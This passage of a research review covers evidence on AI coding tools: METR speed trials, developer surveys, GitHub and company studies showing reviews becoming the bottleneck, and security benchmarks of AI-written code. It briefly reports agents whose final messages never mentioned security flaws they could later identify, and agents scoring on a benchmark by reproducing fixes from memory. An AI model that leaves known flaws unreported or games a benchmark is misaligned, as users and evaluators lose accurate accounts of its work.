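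METR is considering other designs, but each has a drawback. Giving everyone the same set task would stop people from withholding work, but the task would be artificial, like the toy server. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would make even more people refuse to take part.

None of these experiments included non-programmers, who make up most users of platforms like Lovable. A trial with them would need a different comparison, such as one between an AI platform and a traditional website builder.

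### What developers report about their own speed

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can include people unwilling to give up AI for an experiment. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

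The trials report changes in time and the survey reports multiples of speed. Dividing the time without AI by the time with AI puts them on the same scale:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Speed compared with no AI | 95% interval for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers building a toy server, 2022 | −56% | 2.3 times | 1.3 to 9 |
| Experts on their own projects, early 2025 | +19% | 0.84 times | 0.72 to 0.98 |
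| The same experts' own estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 times | – |
| Returning experts, late 2025 | −18% | 1.2 times | 0.92 to 1.6 |
| New participants, late 2025 | −4% | 1.04 times | 0.92 to 1.2 |
| Median survey answer, early 2026 | −67% | 3 times | – |

The survey and the late-2025 trial were only months apart, so better tools can hardly explain the whole difference between their results. The survey probably attracted the kind of enthusiasts the trial lost. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, and many other respondents came from the professional networks of METR's staff. The true average for early 2026 is probably between the two figures, but this evidence can't narrow it much further.

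METR removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for inconsistent or impossible replies. It then looked closely at seven people who had claimed on at least two questions that AI made their work at least 10 times as valuable. In the two cases where METR could see the work, it was confident that the respondents had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

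Larger surveys mostly show that people feel more productive. DORA, a research team at Google, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. According to Scientific American, 90% used AI at work and more than 80% said it had made them more productive, but teams that used more AI also had to undo or repair more of their released changes.

News reports on Stack Overflow's 2025 survey disagree about its results on agents. Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* reported that 69% of agent users said agents boosted their productivity. Tech Brew (2025) put the figure at a little over half. The two may have used answers to different questions. In a smaller poll in April, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 52% of software architects and 50% of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers. Daily use suggests that people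 find the tools worthwhile, but it is weak evidence of how much time they save.

### What happens during a vibe-coding session

Most of the people in these trials and surveys were professionals who may have read their code closely. *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) looked at vibe coding itself by analyzing 20 YouTube videos. Seven showed people at work, with about 16 hours of footage and 254 prompts, and the other 13 showed people talking about their experiences. The study had no comparison without AI, so it can't show how much time vibe coding saves, but it does show how people can lose time.

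The title refers to the common habit of repeating a failed request in slightly different words and hoping for a better result. The next attempt sometimes succeeded, but the same error could also come back several times. Even fixing a small fault could take an unpredictable number of attempts.

People who could read the code had a way to get past repeated errors. One professional checked the results of 28 of 54 prompts and could then tell the tool exactly which part of the page to correct. At the other extreme, a person without a professional background worked for nearly five hours without opening a file, and more than half of their 79 prompts contained a copied error message. "I assume the AI knows what it's doing", the person said, while complaining of getting the same errors again.

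Limited knowledge also led people to ask for the wrong thing. When two database operations interfered with each other, the same person asked for delays between them. A programmer would have used a lock, which makes one operation wait for the other. Someone else thought they were building a mobile app and later learned it was a website.

People also spent over 20% of the livestreamed time waiting for the AI, according to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which summarizes the study. The figure was about 4% in METR's early-2025 trial. Some people used the time for other work or sent several prompts at once.

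People on camera also perform for an audience. One person announced "full out vibe coding" and accepted a batch of changes without reading them, but at other times looked at the code. The seven sessions are too few to show how common these habits are.

### Why speed, value and the feeling of speed differ

The METR trials tried to measure speed on a task, meaning the time it takes with AI compared with the time the same task would take without it. The value of a developer's work also depends on which tasks they choose, how good the results are, and how much of the job is programming.

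Programming is often only part of a developer's job, so AI speeds up the whole job less than it speeds up the coding. Suppose a developer spends four hours a day writing code and four hours in meetings, planning and talking to customers. If AI doubles their coding speed, the same work takes six hours instead of eight, so they are 1.33 times as productive. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic, whose contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, Kwa estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output.

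People also use AI for things they would otherwise not have done. In one of METR's examples, an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works as usual for the other 36. Without AI, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic appears to be 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would never have spent three weeks building that website by hand. If it is worth no more than four hours of ordinary research, the value of the week's work has not increased.

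Measurements of speed can also understate a tool's value. A tool that lets someone who can't program make a useful website may be very valuable to them, even though there is no earlier speed to compare it with. Possible harm also has to count. If the agent leaves out the ownership check, the clinic manager gets a working site slightly sooner, which would look like a gain if only time were measured.

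Developers' sense of how much faster they work can differ from both. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated their speedup by about 40 percentage points, but people sometimes underestimate it. The freelancers who built the toy server guessed on average that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, when their time had fallen by 56%. The group without Copilot gave the same average guess after watching a one-minute video about it. METR's developers barely changed their estimate, predicting a time saving of 24% and afterwards reporting 20%. Both results suggest that people's estimates reflect what they expect of the tool more than what happened when they used it.

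Developers can't easily learn from experience whether AI saves them time, because nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions. The developers in METR's study were fairly good at judging how long a task would take compared with other tasks. Their predicted and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6, both with AI and without. But a developer who lost an hour to a bad suggestion couldn't see that the same task would have taken half an hour by hand.

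Fast, visible progress can be satisfying regardless of its value. Digital Humanities Now's *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher on two months of intensive work with Claude. Ronacher felt great about quite a few of the tools he built, then realized that they went unused or did not work as planned.

### Which tasks gain most and least

The best evidence for a large gain is on small, self-contained programs with a clear description. The toy-server experiment directly supports such a gain, and today's agents are far more capable than the Copilot of 2022, but the experiment tested only one task. In METR's follow-up, the new participants included people with smaller and younger projects, where one might expect a larger gain, but their measured gain was only 4%. The missing tasks may explain why it was so small.

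Vibe coding probably speeds up prototyping a lot as well, though the evidence is mostly self-reported. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of such accounts from outside the academic literature, lists fast prototyping among the reasons people give for vibe coding, along with claims of cutting work from weeks to hours. These claims are plausible because a prototype can leave out unusual cases, long-term maintenance and much of the security. If the prototype goes into real use, developers lose some of the saved time to extra work later.

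The evidence for unfamiliar languages and tools is moderate and somewhat mixed. In the early-2025 trial, AI slowed developers down less on kinds of work they had little experience with. One developer who had never used Git hooks (small programs that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought AI had saved three hours. However, Scientific American reports that when Anthropic tested engineers on a software library new to them, those using AI were only slightly faster, a statistically insignificant difference, and then did worse on a quiz about the library.

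Developers may gain the most speed, but some of the least value, when they use AI assistants to build small personal tools, such as a dashboard for their own data. The evidence for this comes from survey answers and individual stories like Ronacher's.

Experts who maintain large, old projects they know well gained least. The early-2025 trial supports this, and it is stronger evidence than most of the above because it used real tasks and random assignment. But it covered only 16 people, and the tools they used are now out of date. The ten who returned later in the year were probably faster with AI than without, so the slowdown it found may well have disappeared.

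Developers who gain the most speed therefore tend to be less able to check the result. A programmer working in a new language saves the most typing and searching, but is less likely to notice that the code is missing an ownership check.

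## How much of the extra code becomes finished software

The METR trials timed single tasks, but in most companies each code change also has to be reviewed by a colleague, tested and released before people can use it. Two large studies from 2026 followed code through these later steps. In both, finished work grew much less than the amount of code.

### From commits to releases on GitHub

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records of their work with confidential Microsoft data on who used GitHub Copilot and when. It distinguished three generations of tool: autocomplete, interactive agents that work under a developer's supervision, and autonomous agents that work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

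Their method is a matched event study. For each developer who started using a tool, the researchers did the following:

1. They picked a similar developer who never adopted the tool and who had made a pull request on the same date one year earlier.
2. They measured each person's weekly output against that person's own average over the previous 11 weeks.
3. They followed both for 30 weeks and counted the difference between them as the effect of the tool.

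They went back a year because many developers who seem not to use AI today use it privately, which would make them a poor comparison group. The main estimates come from weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting. Developers who take up a new tool usually keep the old ones, so the last column adds the three effects together:

| Weekly output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
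|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

In round numbers, commits rise by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% when interactive agents are added, and by 180% when autonomous agents are added too. Projects rise by only 50%, and releases, which are numbered versions of a program packaged for its users, rise by 30%. There is no release figure for autonomous agents because they can't publish releases themselves.

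The number of lines of code is the least informative measure, since agents tend to write wordy code. "Projects worked on" counts the different projects a developer contributed to in a week, so a 50% increase doesn't mean that people completed 50% more projects.

The 180% is also an average of individual percentages, which gives occasional programmers as much weight as full-time ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make 11% more commits. In the study, interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

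The figure for releases excludes most developers, because they had published no release in the weeks before they adopted a tool and the researchers can't calculate a percentage change from zero. Anyone who published a first program thanks to AI is therefore missing. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, but the estimates for Copilot's interactive agent and for Codex were close to zero. Different kinds of developers chose these tools, so the difference doesn't prove that Claude Code is better.

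Counting releases also ignores how much is in each one. A project that publishes a version every month publishes twelve a year, however much code its developers write. In a blog post also called *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a reader of the paper objected to economists imposing a "production hierarchy" on work as messy and non-linear as software engineering.

### Did the tools cause the increase?

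Nobody assigned these tools to developers at random. A developer might try an agent just as a big project begins, when they would have written more code anyway.

To see how large this error could be, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, a tool for packaging programs. Both showed a burst of activity that soon faded. The researchers interpreted the GitHub Pro results as showing no lasting effect, while Docker users settled at 23% more commits. Docker may make people more productive, but even if the whole 23% came from busy periods, that would explain only a small part of the 109% for interactive agents.

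The timing also suggests that the tools were responsible. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect fell and then levelled off, but it rose sharply after Anthropic released the model Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. A busy period that happened to begin in early 2025 would not explain a second jump nine months later.

The study covers only public projects, so it misses most of the code that companies write for themselves. Demirer and Musolff are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which sells Copilot and supplied the Copilot data. However, the finding that most of the extra code never leads to a release does not obviously help Microsoft sell Copilot.

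A later version of the study may show an even wider gap. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that more than 500,000 developers produced 240% more commits and 80% more projects, but still only 30% more releases.

A third team found a far smaller effect even on commits. For the *Science* article *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognize AI-written functions, the small named blocks that make up a program. Their human examples were mainly functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. For matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each function in English and another write code from the description. They then ran the detector on more than 30 million commits that 160,097 developers made to Python projects from 2019 to 2024.

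By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Daniotti and colleagues compared each developer's output with the same person's output at other times, and estimated that going from no AI-written functions to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. If the relationship stayed proportional, developers who used AI to write all their functions would make roughly 12% more commits, far below the 36% increase that Demirer and colleagues found for autocomplete.

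The detector's mistakes explain part of the difference. When it mislabels functions, heavy and light users of AI look more alike than they are, which shrinks the estimated effect. The data also end before coding agents became common, so 3.6% is a poor estimate for 2026.

The two studies also differ in which developers benefited most. In the *Science* study, only experienced developers produced more (6.2%), although newcomers used AI for a larger share of their code. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes more quickly. Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers, but an expert who rarely posts code in public also counts as inactive, so the results may not conflict.

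### Inside companies, more code and slower reviews

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines what happens in companies where colleagues must approve each change, which data from public projects can't show. It uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The August version covers 718 companies and about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a program for managing a team's work. Jira calls a task an issue, and a team marks it as resolved once the code is in use.

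Companies adopted AI at different times, which allowed a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose one company adopts agents in January and another waits a year. If the early company resolves 15% more issues over that year and the late one 10% more, the estimated effect of the agents is 5 percentage points, because the early company would probably have improved by about as much as the late one without them.

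That is only right if the two companies would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on security checks, legal approval and small trials, which take longer at some companies for reasons unrelated to growth. A fast-growing company could still push its approval through sooner, and the researchers would then credit AI with some of that growth. The effect on engineers who used the new tool is also probably larger than the researchers' estimate, because they compare whole companies, including engineers who never opened it.

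After companies adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and made 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. The number of resolved issues rose slightly. That rise could have been chance, but the data were compatible with any increase up to 12%. To check whether larger issues were hiding a gain, the researchers trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

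In November they revised the paper with data up to August 2026 and a different set of companies. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarizes the new results:

| After a company adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | No clear rise; more than 12% ruled out | +14%, borderline |
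| Review time | +49% | +56% (from submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is 13.7%, above the August limit of 12%. Agents improved during the extra months and companies had longer to get used to them, but the change of companies could also have contributed. Finished work now seems to be growing about a third as fast as code.

### Why the code waits for review

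The August figures for review time and comments come from Pipeline Mag, which also reports that reviewers sent back 25% of pull requests for changes, up from 13%. The average size of a pull request did not change. Woodruff reports that in the November version, pull requests waited 60% longer for a review to start, and reviews took 59% longer.

Companies responded by moving people from coding to review. Woodruff reports that work on coding fell by an estimated 23% and work on review rose by 43%. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help immediately, because in 83% of reviews the reviewer already knew that part of the code, and a new employee needs time to learn it. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton about a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes and reviewed them about once a week.

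Open-source projects have the same difficulty, since anyone can submit a pull request but only a few maintainers can accept it. Ronacher (2026) pointed out in *The Final Bottleneck* that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, so reviewers could more or less keep up. By February, the OpenClaw project had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting.

The reviewers might be slower because they have more to read, or because the code is worse. Pipeline Mag favors the second explanation, since reviewers now reject twice the share of pull requests even though the pull requests are no bigger than before. Managers can add reviewers to handle more code, but that does not improve the code being submitted. However, the same junior engineer said that the company had begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. If other companies did the same, reviewers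 would send back more changes even if the code were no worse.

Review may not be the only obstacle. In a post on an earlier draft of the study, Jellyfish suggested that engineers spend some of the saved time testing and cleaning up old code, and that cautious companies use AI mostly for minor repairs rather than new features. Better-tested code is useful, but it doesn't increase the number of issues resolved.

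A slow review is a waste only if the reviewer finds nothing important. Woodruff had expected overloaded reviewers to start approving everything, but changed his mind when he read that bug reports per developer had not risen. He now thinks the delay shows that review is working as a safeguard. He notes that companies paying for engineering analytics are probably more careful than most, and that the study has no data on outages.

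*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that agents can now do everything human review is for, at lower cost, so compulsory human review creates an appearance of assurance and delays delivery. But reviewers ask for changes to a quarter of pull requests, which counts against this view unless most of those changes are trivial or an agent would have asked for them too. Companies have not yet handed review over to agents. Nearly 80% had used AI review tools by March 2026, but Pipeline Mag reports that the tools took part in only 11% of pull requests.

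### The arithmetic of a weak link

Economists call a step that holds back all the others a weak link. How much it holds them back depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At an elasticity of zero, it can't make up for the shortage at all, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without more wheels. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between the code that arrives at each stage and the human effort applied to it, which is low enough that extra code is of little use without more human effort.

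A simple version of their model has one stage and gives both inputs equal weight:

$$Y = \left(0.5\,A^{-3} + 0.5\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $Y$ is finished output, $A$ is the work that AI speeds up and $H$ is the human effort that follows. All three start at 1. The exponent is $(0.25 - 1)/0.25 = -3$, where 0.25 is the elasticity.

Suppose AI raises $A$ to 2.8, which corresponds to 180% more commits, and $H$ stays at 1. Then $2.8^{-3}$ is about 0.046, the bracket comes to 0.523, and $Y$ is 1.24, so almost three times as much code gives 24% more finished software. As $A$ grows further, $A^{-3}$ approaches zero and $Y$ approaches $0.5^{-1/3} = 1.26$, so even an unlimited supply of code can't raise output by more than 26%.

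More human effort raises output by far more. If $A$ is 2.8 and $H$ rises by a quarter, output is 53% above its starting point. So it makes sense for companies to move engineers from writing code to reviewing it, as the companies in Chen and Stratton's study did.

The equal weights are only an illustration. Demirer and colleagues use them in an appendix to derive the 26% limit, but the weights that best fit their data are 0.75 for the incoming code and 0.25 for human effort. With those weights, one stage would turn 2.8 times the code into 52% more output, with a limit of 59%. Their full model then applies the formula five times, from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and finally releases. Each stage uses the output of the one before:

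$$G_s = \left(0.75\,G_{s-1}^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

$G_s$ is output at stage $s$ relative to its level without AI. Autocomplete is the cleanest test because it helps only with typing code. Starting from its 228% increase in lines, the formula gives these results:

| Stage | Model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Files | +54% | +51% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% |
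| Releases | +9% | +10% |

The model fits these five numbers well, but the researchers chose its two parameters to match them, and they describe the model as highly stylized. It also holds human effort fixed at every stage, while real developers can use the time they save to do more work on later steps.

In the model, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10% after five stages. Interactive agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, agents must already be doing more than typing code, for example by summarizing changes for the reviewer. Demirer and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from commits and pull requests, which also rose more than expected from the extra code alone. The limit therefore applies only to tools that just help with typing code, such as autocomplete, because agents can also take over some of the later work.

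According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's model forecasts that software output will rise by 58% by 2031 and then level off if review doesn't speed up, and by 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding. A company can speed up review by making changes smaller and tests better, or by no longer checking properly. Either would shorten the average review time, so a manager can't tell from that number alone which has happened.

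### More apps, but no more use

Someone also has to want a program once it is released, so Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces. On Apple's App Store, new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Google Play's numbers recovered somewhat after a long decline, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

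In the three stores where the researchers could measure use, the apps launched in a given month drew no more ratings or downloads in total over their first three months than those launched in earlier months. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

The new apps may be worse, or people may not have time for more apps, however good they are. The data can't separate these explanations. Three months is also a short time for an app to find its users, and ratings don't show how much an app is worth to the few people who use it.

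### Do people who build alone escape the bottleneck?

The piano teacher with a booking site has no reviewer and can publish as soon as the agent finishes. Neither study shows how much finished software such people produce. Demirer and colleagues left out Lovable and Replit because these platforms are mainly for non-developers, and Chen and Stratton studied companies with engineering teams.

Someone working alone is justified in avoiding part of the delay from code review. *The End of Code Review* lists four purposes of review: finding defects, keeping the style consistent, spreading knowledge within the team, and keeping everyone aware of changes. A person without colleagues has little use for the last three.

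Whether they also need someone to look for defects depends on who else uses the program. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that someone who programs alone, for nobody else's use, faces a different problem from a team that looks after a decade-old application. If the piano teacher builds a practice timer for a personal laptop, trying it out is enough of a check. A mistake wastes a few minutes, so skipping review saves time overall.

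Many such tools never reach a marketplace or get a numbered release, so the studies above would miss them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a survey in which 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build what it needed with coding agents. These answers don't show how much money the organizations saved or whether the replacements work well. The paper includes checking, maintenance, repairs and expected failures in the cost of a home-made tool. Agents clearly make the first version cheaper, but it is less clear that they reduce these other costs.

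The clinic's website is different because it holds other people's records. In the weak-link formula, publishing unread code seems to get around the weak link only if "output" means a page that is online. If it means a page that shows each patient only their own appointments, a person or a tool still has to check this, and the manager skipped that check.

In Chen and Stratton's figures, professional engineers using agents had a quarter of their pull requests sent back, which gives some idea of what a reviewer might have caught. The share of vibe-coded changes that are faulty may differ, since reviewers also object to style and a company's program is more complicated than a booking site. The clinic manager sends back only what visibly fails. The manager gets a faster launch, but the patients bear most of the risk without knowing that nobody read the code.

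## Laboratory tests of the security of AI-written code

Researchers test the security of AI-written code by giving AI tools the same programming tasks and then attacking the finished programs. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions were vulnerable in situations where mistakes are easy to make (cited in Wu, Ge and colleagues, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, 2026). Later tests cover whole features and applications, and check both whether the code works and whether it is secure.

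### How a benchmark scores security

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. In a security benchmark, each task needs a description of a feature, a test that the feature works, and a test that runs a known attack. The AI tool receives the description but neither test.

Suppose the task is the clinic's page for patient records. In the functional test, Ana signs in and requests her own record, number 17. In the security test, she requests Ben's record, number 18, and the server should refuse. Three possible programs would score as follows:

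| Program | Functional test | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| Sends any record to anyone signed in | Pass | Fail |
| Refuses every request | Fail | Pass |
| Sends patients only their own record | Pass | Pass |

The program that refuses everything has a perfect security score and is useless. Researchers therefore report two shares of all tasks: those where the code works, and those where it works and is also secure. From these one can calculate how much of the working code is insecure:

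$$\text{insecure share of working code} = 1 - \frac{\text{works and is secure}}{\text{works}}$$

In a hypothetical test, an old model solves 40 of 100 tasks, 10 of them securely, and a new model solves 80, 20 of them securely. The new model solves twice as many tasks securely, but 75% of each model's working solutions are insecure. Someone who publishes any code that works therefore runs the same risk per feature with either model.

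Tests can be faulty, so Wu and colleagues checked theirs by running them on code with real flaws and on the repaired versions. The flawed code had to pass the functional test and fail the security test, and the repaired code had to pass both. They also pasted the lines of the repair into the flawed code as comments, which have no effect on what a program does. They dropped any security test that this version passed, because the test only matched certain words.

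Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that a security test can prove that a program has a flaw but not that it has none. In the results below, "secure" therefore means only that the code withstood a particular set of attacks.

### Rebuilding features that people once got wrong

SusVibes is the best-known benchmark aimed at vibe coding. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, made its tasks from mistakes in open-source Python projects:

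1. They found a commit that repaired a vulnerability and added tests for it.
2. They went back to the version just before the repair, in which the feature worked but had the flaw.
3. One AI agent deleted the feature's code, and another wrote a request for the feature that did not mention the security problem.
4. The project's older tests became the functional tests, and the tests added with the repair became the security tests.

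The tool under test then has to write the feature again. It can read the rest of the project and run its code. The current version of the benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness, while an earlier version had 200 tasks covering 77. The projects average 236,000 lines, and a reference solution changes about 175 of them.

Zhao and colleagues tested three agents with four models from 2025. SWE-agent, a research tool, solved the most tasks when paired with Claude Sonnet 4. Its code worked in 57.0% of the tasks (106 of 186) but was both working and secure in only 11.8% (22 of 186), which means 79% of the working solutions were insecure. With the same agent, Gemini 3 Pro produced working code in only 37.1% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure in 12.9%, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4's.

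Not all of these flaws would expose customer data. In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks a password in Django, a popular web framework. Its function returned immediately if an account had no usable password, while a safe version takes about as long as it would for any other account. An attacker who measures the response times can work out which usernames exist. That helps with later attacks but exposes no records, yet the benchmark counts it the same as a much worse flaw.

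*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tries to recreate the original mistake more closely by giving the agent each project as it was just before the commit that introduced the flaw. A flaw may sit in a project for years before someone repairs it, and the code around it changes in that time. The 105 tasks come from 41 C and C++ projects and concern memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code in 46.7% of tasks and working code with no detected flaw in 23.8%, so about half of its working solutions had no detected flaw. A booking site would rarely have this kind of error, because languages such as JavaScript manage memory automatically.

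### Building whole applications, and completing short pieces of code

*BaxBench* (2025) tested 11 models on writing the server part of an application from scratch, which is closer to what happens on a vibe-coding platform. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. Attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs, according to the summary in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026).

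SecurityWeek reports that the security company Tenzai had Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin each build the same three complete applications from identical prompts. Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications, an average of 4.6 each, with severities from low to critical. The tools generally avoided flaws that well-established practices prevent. The result is useful because the test used ordinary applications rather than features with a history of mistakes, but the sample is small and Tenzai has an interest in finding vulnerabilities.

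Veracode, which sells security testing, has given successive generations of models the same 80 short coding tasks, each of which they can complete safely or unsafely. In 2025, 45% of the results across more than 100 models had a vulnerability, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). In July 2026, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average pass rate of 56% and concluded that security had stalled.

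That average includes every model since testing began, so a few new ones hardly change it. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), GPT-5.5 leads the eleven newest models with 68%, but six of them score between 50% and 53%, below the average for all models. The best models have therefore improved, but most new ones have not. The weakest area in the published highlights is cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text runs as code in someone else's browser, as on the receptionist's list at the clinic. Only 15% of the results were safe against it, according to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026).

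Veracode compares how often AI-written code is secure with how often it is valid, meaning that a computer can read it as a program. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports that over 95% of the code is valid. But valid code may still do the wrong thing, so these figures don't show how often a model writes code that both works and is secure.

### Has security improved with capability?

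The clearest evidence comes from running the same tasks on older and newer models. Endor Labs, another security company, has tested newer agents on the 200-task version of SusVibes. It corrected many of the scores after finding scoring errors and agents that had reproduced fixes from memory (Compagna, 2026, *Recall, not reasoning*).

In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the highest score for code that is both working and secure is 24.0%, by Cursor with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its code worked in 84.9% of tasks. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code at the same rate in March, but scored only 11.2% for code that was both working and secure.

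Later versions of Claude Opus did better. With Cursor, 13% of the working solutions were secure for Opus 4.6 in March, 23% for Opus 4.7 in April and 27% for Opus 4.8 in May. Hyrax (2026) reports Endor Labs' June result for Claude Fable 5, in which 59.8% of the solutions worked and 19.0% both worked and were secure. So 32% of the working solutions were secure, and about two thirds still had the flaw.

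Santos de Moura and colleagues followed seven families of models over three generations. They used CWEval, a set of 119 small functions in five languages, and had each of 32 models write every function 100 times. In all seven families, the newest model wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest, but some working code in every family still failed the security tests.

The researchers mainly report the gap, in percentage points, between the share of code that works and the share that both works and is secure. For OpenAI's largest models, the gap fell from about 31 points with GPT-4o to 10 with GPT-5, then rose to 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol. For Google's largest models, it barely changed, from 31 points with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that understates Google's progress. The share of code that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and was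 secure rose from about 38% to 66%, so the insecure share of working code fell from 44% to 30%.

Some flaws came back in newer models. When a function had to search a text, older models often used a plain search. The newest flagship models of three families treated the user's search term as a regular expression, a small language for describing patterns. This code was more sophisticated but less safe, because an attacker can submit a pattern that takes a computer a very long time to process. Programmers who switch to a newer model therefore can't assume that every kind of flaw will become rarer.

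The *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, or LSCBench, tests several leading models of mid-2026 on harder tasks. Wu and colleagues turned each of 150 real flaws into three tasks: writing the functions that contained it, rewriting the files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Depending on the model, the code passed the functional tests in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 25.1% both correctly and securely. It avoided the same flaw in all three versions of a task only 12% of the time. Several team members work at Alibaba, whose Qwen model helped build the tasks and was one of the six models tested, though it scored in the middle.

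An agent's own tests may miss security flaws, as one case from LSCBench shows. Kimi K3 had to write a class that imports data from uploaded archives. It wrote 207 lines, tested them, fixed a problem with damaged archives, and finished with 33 checks of its own. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it let an uploaded file determine which kinds of objects the program would create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted reader that prevents this.

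The results also differ by type of flaw: across the six models, 34% of attempts were both working and secure when the task involved memory safety, 24% for injection, 18% for access control, and less than 1% when the program had to withhold sensitive information. Wu and colleagues explain that careful programmers include some checks, such as whether a list is long enough, as part of writing good code. But, as at the clinic, nobody can tell from the code alone who may see which data.

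The code already in a project also affects how secure AI-written additions are. Sun and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. In one version of each task, similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary security check, and in the other version it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code had the check and in 42% when it didn't. The difference was between 25 and 49 percentage points for all five models tested, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

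When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to review its flawed code, it identified the flaw 76% of the time, though none of its final messages had warned about it. In the clinic's software, one address without an ownership check could become the pattern for the next ten.

A much better result appears in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026). Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 attempted 48 tasks five times each, with a prompt that asked for working code. It succeeded in 94.2% of attempts, and in 86.7% the code was secure as well. The table puts this beside the other results:

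| Test | Tool or model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, original | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 12% | 79% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 85% | 24% | 72% |
| LSCBench | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 25% | 72% |
| SecureVibeBench | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 24% | 49% |
| CWEval | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 30% |
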